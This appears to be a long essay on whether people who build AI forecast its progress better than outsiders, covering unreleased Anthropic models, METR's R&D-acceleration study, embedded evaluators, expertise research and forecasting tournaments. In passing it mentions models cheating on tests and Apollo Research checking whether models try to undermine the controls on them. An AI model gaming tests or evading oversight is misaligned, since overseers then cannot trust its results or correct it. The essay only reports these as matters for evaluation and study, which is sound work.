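The clearest historical cases of an inside advantage involve models that a company had and the public did not. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The method behind OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, existed under the name Q* by November 2023, ten months before o1's release in September 2024. Press reports mentioned Q* in 2023, but outsiders could not tell how good it was. People who knew had a real advantage in predicting the next year's scores in mathematics and programming.

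When Buck and Anders wrote their post, they thought this advantage had mostly disappeared, because competition was forcing companies to release models soon after training them. Even when Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model, it published test results a month after it began using the model internally.

By the autumn this looked less true. METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic had three recent models it had not released. It finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Staff therefore had Model 2 for more than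 three months before the public heard of it.

Anthropic combines test results into an index, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) gives scores that it attributes to METR's appendix. Model 4 scored 178.6, and the released models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5. The gap between Model 4 and Opus 5.5 was about twice the gap between the two released models.

The unreleased models also affected estimates of how quickly AI is improving. Anthropic had already published an estimate that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR included the newer models and got 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress,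 and that the unreleased models rule this out. They do make that reading harder to defend. But 1.7 is well inside METR's interval, so anyone who believed Anthropic's published figure already knew roughly how much progress had sped up.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which has a public version and a private one, is a better example of what outsiders were missing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought that those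 models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The public version was a defensible summary, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the speedup was below a factor of 2, which outsiders learned of about three months later.

METR's findings surprised some of the best-informed outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz, who had no special access, was not very surprised. People at the companies had said publicly for months that what they saw pointed to very fast progress, and he had believed them. In this case, outsiders had heard the main conclusion but could not check it.

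### Algorithms

Buck Shlegeris considers technical secrets the least important kind of inside knowledge for safety, though he gives some that mattered. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, formulas for dividing a fixed amount of computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, and a smaller model trained on more text could be noticeably better for the same computing power. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published it. An outsider who extended the old trend would have underestimated the next models.

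Inside knowledge can also be a reason to expect slower progress. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains in AI agents. Another OpenAI secret was the use of reinforcement learning to improve a model's written reasoning, although he has heard that the company wrongly assumed its rivals already knew.

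Shlegeris doubts that the leading companies have many valuable secrets left, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best private ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. If the companies had many such secrets, the gap should be larger. But he grants that some developers of open-weight models train them on the output of stronger private models, which lets them copy results without knowing the methods. A commenter on Buck and Anders added that open-weight models look closer than they are, because their developers concentrate on programming and similar tasks and do less to keep test questions out of the training data. These objections make the argument fairly weak.

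Another commenter said that insiders know about unproven ideas as well as secret discoveries. Some staff think about and try ideas years before the company knows whether they will work. Many of these ideas fail, and the company neglects others that turn out to matter. Still, the commenter found knowledge of this early work a far better guide to where AI is heading than social media posts. It should help most with forecasts a year or two ahead.

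### What insiders cannot see

An employee of OpenAI is an outsider at Anthropic. Companies track rumours about one another, and Shlegeris often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, but employees usually have to wait like everyone else for firm information about a rival. Companies also restrict some work to small groups of staff. Shlegeris guesses that becoming a technical employee would close more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive. Because of these limits, some employees who speak about "what the labs know" are partly guessing.

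Insiders have also been badly surprised. ChatGPT's reception in 2022 seems to have astonished even the people who built it. They knew what the model could do but did not foresee how the public would react. At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which was much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies. One commenter suggested that inside knowledge can even be a handicap, because people who are sure their company has the secret to something may ignore outside research on it.

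Insiders can also misjudge their own company. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey as too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about risk.

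The people with the most data were unsure too. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to put it together. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

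### When the gap would widen

Competition narrows the gap because a company that holds back a good model may lose customers to a rival. Buck and Anders expect the gap to widen if one company gets far enough ahead, most likely because its models are speeding up its research. Such a company could keep its best models for internal use, and its staff might gossip less. Outsiders might also learn less from the products it did release, because a tool that delivers a finished report or program can hide much of what the underlying model did.

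If METR is right that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, a 2.5-month lead today represents roughly as much progress as a five-month lead did then.

The causes of that acceleration are also what a company has most reason to hide. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Whatever the motive, the episode weakens Shlegeris's view that technical secrets matter little for safety, because once the main worry is how fast AI can improve AI, the methods that speed up research are evidence about the danger.

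Outsiders who see only released models may also find problems too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

### Letting outsiders in

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, though a company can propose another interval. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so they do little to inform ordinary readers. Even the officials may be relying on a report almost three months old, which is longer than the advantage Shlegeris estimated insiders have.

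The more ambitious remedy is to put independent evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would do this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had put a weaker version in place.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR was getting employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.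 METR's study of research speed began before this arrangement and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs approval before it publishes. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company they review.

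OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and given each a limited task. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

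These assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that outsiders normally cannot. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the assessors appear to have less freedom than employees to talk to staff. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI seems to let only two of the four groups talk to its staff, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

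According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule matters most for learning how the company behaves under pressure, since much of that evidence is what people say to each other. Staff may be cautious anyway. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

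## When does hands-on experience make someone a good forecaster?

Inside information goes out of date, but people also credit AI developers with an intuition for the technology from working on it every day. Psychologists have studied this kind of intuition for decades, and it tends to be reliable when the same sort of event has happened many times and the person soon learned how each one turned out. Some AI development work meets these conditions, but predicting when AI will reach human level doesn't. Neither does judging how much an AI tool speeds up one's own work, though that sounds far easier.

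### Regularity and feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein trust a professional's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had built his career on studying the mistakes of confident experts, while Klein had studied experts who got things right under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed.

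Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions, because infections produce early signs and a nurse soon learns whether she was right. The nurses could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found that they were responding to real signs, some of them missing from the medical literature. People who pick shares lack such reliable signs, because if public information reliably showed that a share was cheap, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

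An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether experience has made them a good forecaster. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

A person can also be good at one task and bad at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. Auditors may be good at checking accounts and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Success at the familiar task can make people overconfident about the other one. None of this is very controversial among specialists. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s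 that such expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

### From next month's training run to extinction

An engineer at a frontier company who has to predict how next month's training run will go is in roughly the nurse's position. Before an expensive run, developers train smaller models and use scaling laws to estimate how well the full-sized one will predict text. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count these laws among the inputs with real predictive value for AI forecasts. The engineer has seen many runs, including failed ones, and learns within weeks whether this one is on course. If she thinks it looks unhealthy, her colleagues should probably check it even if she can't say why. Her feel for the run is less useful for predicting which jobs the finished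 model will be able to do.

Forecasting next year's benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI) only partly meets the conditions. Scores often follow fairly smooth trends, and forecasters get a clear answer after a year. But an engineer with eight years in the field has had at most eight chances to practice one-year forecasts, and the tests keep changing. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. Someone who just extends the trend in published scores may forecast about as well as the engineer does.

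The engineer's company can also train its model for a particular test. If she then predicts the score correctly, her success may reflect the company's control over the result more than her insight into it. Kahneman and Klein give the extreme example of a doctor in the early twentieth century who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself.

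Human-level AI has never arrived before, so nobody has practised predicting it and had feedback. Sarma and colleagues say that the field has no resolved forecasts of it to check calibration against, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Language models drafted most of their report and researchers checked the facts, but the disagreement it describes matches what Anthropic's and OpenAI's own staff have said in public. Such wide disagreement is a reason to doubt these people's intuition, as it would be if neonatal nurses disagreed that much about which babies were ill.

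Nobody can get practice at predicting human extinction, but experience helps with some steps of the argument that AI could cause it. An engineer who has watched hundreds of models cheat on tests may have a well-founded sense of how the next one will cheat. But whether such cheating could lead to catastrophe also depends on what governments, armies and rival companies do, which she has had no practice predicting.

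Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, and a forecast can rest on explicit reasoning instead. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around 1758. He had no practice at predicting the return of comets and died before he could check his prediction, but he had Newton's theory of gravity. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. A forecast of human-level AI or extinction may still rest on a good argument, but a listener has to examine the argument, because the forecaster's hands-on experience doesn't show that it is sound.

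### Tetlock's experts

The best-known evidence on experts who lack useful feedback comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. From the 1980s to 2003, he asked them questions about the future of particular countries, typically whether there would be more of something, less of it, or about the same amount. The experts gave a probability for each possible answer, more than 80,000 in all. They also answered questions outside their own fields, so that Tetlock could see how much specialist knowledge helped.

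Specialists forecast about as well as experts from other fields, who knew roughly what a careful newspaper reader would know. Both groups beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. But simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, beat the experts, and formal statistical models beat them by more. The experts did worst on long-range questions, where their accuracy fell towards chance.

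Kahneman and Klein overstate what Tetlock found when they conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They argue that history depends on accidents too small to foresee, such as the sex of the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. But if simple extrapolation beat the experts, there was some regularity that the experts failed to exploit. Kahneman and Klein themselves say that formulas can outperform people when the clues are weak, largely because a formula applies the same rule every time.

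The accuracy of Tetlock's experts depended more on how they thought than on what they specialised in. Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, he divided them into hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, and foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to build a persuasive case for whatever they already expected.

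Forecasters have more to extrapolate from on AI timelines than on Tetlock's questions, because the computing power that companies use to train models has grown much more steadily than anything in politics. But this does little to support the builders' claim to special authority, since outsiders can extrapolate from the same published figures. Later tournaments on AI questions test the builders more directly.

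### Judging one's own work

A programmer deciding whether a tool saves her time seems to have a far easier task than someone predicting a country's future, because she does the work herself every day. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such judgments in a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. AI was allowed on 136 of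 the 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models available in the first half of 2025.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

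Outside experts did even worse. Becker and colleagues described the trial in detail to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, some of whom worked at frontier companies, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts 38%. The machine-learning experts knew how such models worked, but their forecasts were almost no better than the economists'.

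The programmers could predict how long each task would take moderately well. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why they could do this but couldn't judge the difference between the two ways of working. A programmer who finishes a task learns how long it took but not how long it would have taken the other way, so years of practice teach her little about the difference.

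Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster. But Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that programmers were trading speed for ease.

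The trial was small, and its setting was hard for AI because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had strict standards, many of them unwritten. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up people who were starting something new or working on unfamiliar code. The tools they tested are also long out of date. But the trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge how a tool affects their own work, even whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

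METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers appeared to be 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits appeared to be 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on speed.

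METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

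Programmers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that they find it valuable. It is weaker evidence that AI makes them faster, because the programmers in the first trial wrongly believed that it did.

METR has since tried other measurements. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) looked at seven METR technical staff and estimated that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher who did the analysis regards this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, since doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't make a person's work ten times as valuable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.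 Speed can increase more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build in minutes an elaborate chart that would have taken days by hand and wouldn't have been worth the time.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and their estimates are self-reported. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

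### From the workbench to the user

A programmer can measure her own speed correctly and still not know how much the users of her software have gained. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and combined the site's public data with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They compared each programmer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with people who seemed not to be using AI at the time would have been less reliable, because many were probably using it privately.

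Commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save as they work, rose by 40% with tools that suggest the next piece of code. They rose by 140% once programmers added agents that write code alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of projects that programmers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions for people to use) by 30%. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that agents that work alone can't release software, so the researchers didn't calculate their effect on releases. It is therefore slightly fairer to compare the 30% rise in releases with the 140% rise in commits, which is still a large gap.

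Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code, test it and decide whether to publish it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all.

Suppose a stage of production needs AI-written code, A, and human review, H, weighted equally. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, its output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while leaving review unchanged raises output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any positive weight on review limits how much more code can raise output unless review also speeds up.

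The gains were even smaller when measured by app use. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

The study measures quality only indirectly and leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. AI may also take over more of the reviewing. But some of the rise in commits may not be extra work, since Becker and colleagues warn that programmers using AI may write longer code or split the same job into more pieces. An engineer who says that AI has transformed her day may be right, but she would need figures she doesn't see at work to know what it has done for everyone else.

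### Doing the work and talking about it

A distinction drawn by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans helps describe what she is qualified to judge. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with the people who do. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, but he did none of their physics and couldn't have built a detector. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered a set of technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were his. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

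Contributory expertise qualifies someone to judge whether a training method works or whether a surprising result is a bug. Someone with only interactional expertise can follow the argument, notice when a claim conflicts with what practitioners believe, and ask good questions. Many policy specialists, forecasters and journalists who follow AI have interactional expertise at best. The complaint that a critic has never trained a model is therefore fair when the critic says a method won't work, but much weaker when the critic accepts the builders' account of what the method can do and argues about the consequences.

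Contributory expertise is also narrow. Collins observes that physicists in a large collaboration learn about most of their own project by talking to colleagues, since each works on only a small part of it. The same must be true at a frontier company. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips running during a training run may know the company's alignment research only from conversation, and may know nothing about the economics of hospitals. If the question is whether AI will replace radiologists, a hospital manager has relevant contributory expertise that the engineer lacks. Collins and Evans also think experts have no special standing on political questions, so being best placed to estimate a risk wouldn't entitle engineers to decide how much of it everyone else should accept.

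### The certainty trough

People with the most direct knowledge are not always the most confident. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The United States never test-fired its long-range missiles along the northern routes they would have taken in a war, so engineers had to work out their wartime accuracy partly from theory. The engineers knew how many assumptions had gone into the official figures, and were less confident than officials who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures themselves. People who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon, such as manned bombers, were also doubtful.

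MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because uncertainty is high among people close to the work, lower among committed users a step away, and higher again further out. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) says the pattern complicates the expectation that people who know a technology best will trust it most, while the ignorant fear it. His graph sketches a pattern that several studies suggest and doesn't plot measurements.

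In AI, who is in the trough depends on the claim. METR's staff are among those who produce the evidence on whether AI makes programmers much more productive, and in METR's survey they reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. An executive who quotes a productivity figure to investors is in the trough, as a committed user of someone else's number. So is a safety campaigner who extends the line on a METR graph to 2028 and leaves out the error bars, even though the two want the public to draw opposite conclusions.

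Jensen Huang, who sells chips and rules out doom, fits the pattern. Yann LeCun favours a different approach to AI and doubts that language models will reach human level, which puts him in a similar position to the supporters of bombers. However, the trough describes confidence in a technology, not confidence in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky is nearly certain of disaster because he has almost no confidence that companies can control a superhuman AI.

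Confident users can also be right, as airline passengers usually are, because engineers have tested the planes. Nobody has done comparable testing for predictions of extinction, so even the people who work most closely with the models lack the kind of knowledge that a missile engineer had about a guidance system.

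## Have builders and AI experts forecast AI better than outsiders?

In 2022, AI experts predicted technical progress somewhat better than superforecasters did. By 2026 the two groups' forecasts were hard to tell apart, and both still expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. These results are weak evidence about the people who build frontier models, because few of the "AI experts" in the studies work at frontier companies. METR's programming trial may still be the closest thing to a direct test. In that trial, machine-learning experts, some from frontier companies, made forecasts that were hardly better than those of economists.

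For most of AI's history, nobody could compare experts' forecasts with outsiders', because people predicted dates for human-level AI and nobody scored the predictions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 such predictions and could not tell the experts' dates from the amateurs'. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a later survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. The team behind that survey had got a median of 2060 a year earlier. Nobody can score either date yet, and a 13-year shift in one year makes the median a weak basis for planning.

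### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose early results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

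Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the median participant and someone at the 57th percentile. Chance could easily explain this gap. Educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

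Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the reading of long passages. A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

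| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but still badly wrong. If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. That comparison is a little harsh, because all four questions came out on the side of fast progress.

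### How strong is the experts' lead?

The ratios in the table measure how strongly each result favours the experts. The experts thought the MATH result was 2.3 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so it should multiply the odds that the experts understood AI better by 2.3.

If the four results were independent, one could multiply the probabilities each group gave them. The product is about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. A reader who started with no preference between the groups would then be nearly certain that the experts understood AI better.

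But the results were not independent, because all four depended mainly on how quickly language models improved. Someone who learned in 2022 that AI would reach olympiad gold within three years would have become much more confident about MATH, which consists of easier competition problems, and probably about the two reading-based tests as well. In the extreme case, a forecaster would treat olympiad gold as guaranteeing the other three results, so their probability for all four would equal their probability for olympiad gold. That was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, which favours the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65, and probably much closer to 3.7. Starting from even odds, 3.7 to 1 gives a probability of 79% in the experts' favour, which justifies leaning towards them without ignoring the superforecasters.

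The experts' results on AI may still overstate their insight, because they were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it. This would have helped the experts' forecasts in AI and hurt them in climate technology without any difference in insight, and it would fit the two groups' similar accuracy over all 38 questions. One episode of unexpectedly fast progress isn't enough to distinguish forecasters who understand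 AI from those who are merely hopeful about it.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Tetlock's experts had likewise failed to beat simple extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have forecast AI test scores very badly, so its good overall result doesn't show that it suits AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

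The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views on extinction to trust more. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill at short-run forecasting may not carry over to estimates of catastrophe, or 38 questions, many on topics such as hydrogen prices, may be too few to show that it does. Either way, an expert's slightly better forecasts than a superforecaster's on MATH are not a reason to trust the expert more on extinction.

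Other tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The tournament's participants mostly underestimated AI. A survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, helps show how people who already expected rapid progress have done. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, it invited its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

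The 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience of AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents were therefore close to the AI safety community in outlook, and few were senior builders.

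Their median forecasts of test scores at the end of 2025 were mostly good.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
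| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was probably partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. On Cybench, where respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low, some had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because skill at hacking would attract unwelcome scrutiny.

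Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the 127 to 149 people who gave a range for each question were all forecasting the same result. A single surprising model would have made most of them miss together.

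People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder forecasts than those who expected it later, at least on FrontierMath, but they were no more accurate. On the AI research benchmarks, their average score was lower by 0.07, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 39% of the time. Forecasting benchmarks well for a year is therefore little evidence for either short or long timelines. This makes sense, because much of the disagreement about timelines is about what benchmark scores mean. Two people can expect the same score on a programming test and differ by decades about when AI could replace programmers.

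### Revenue, public concern and biological risk

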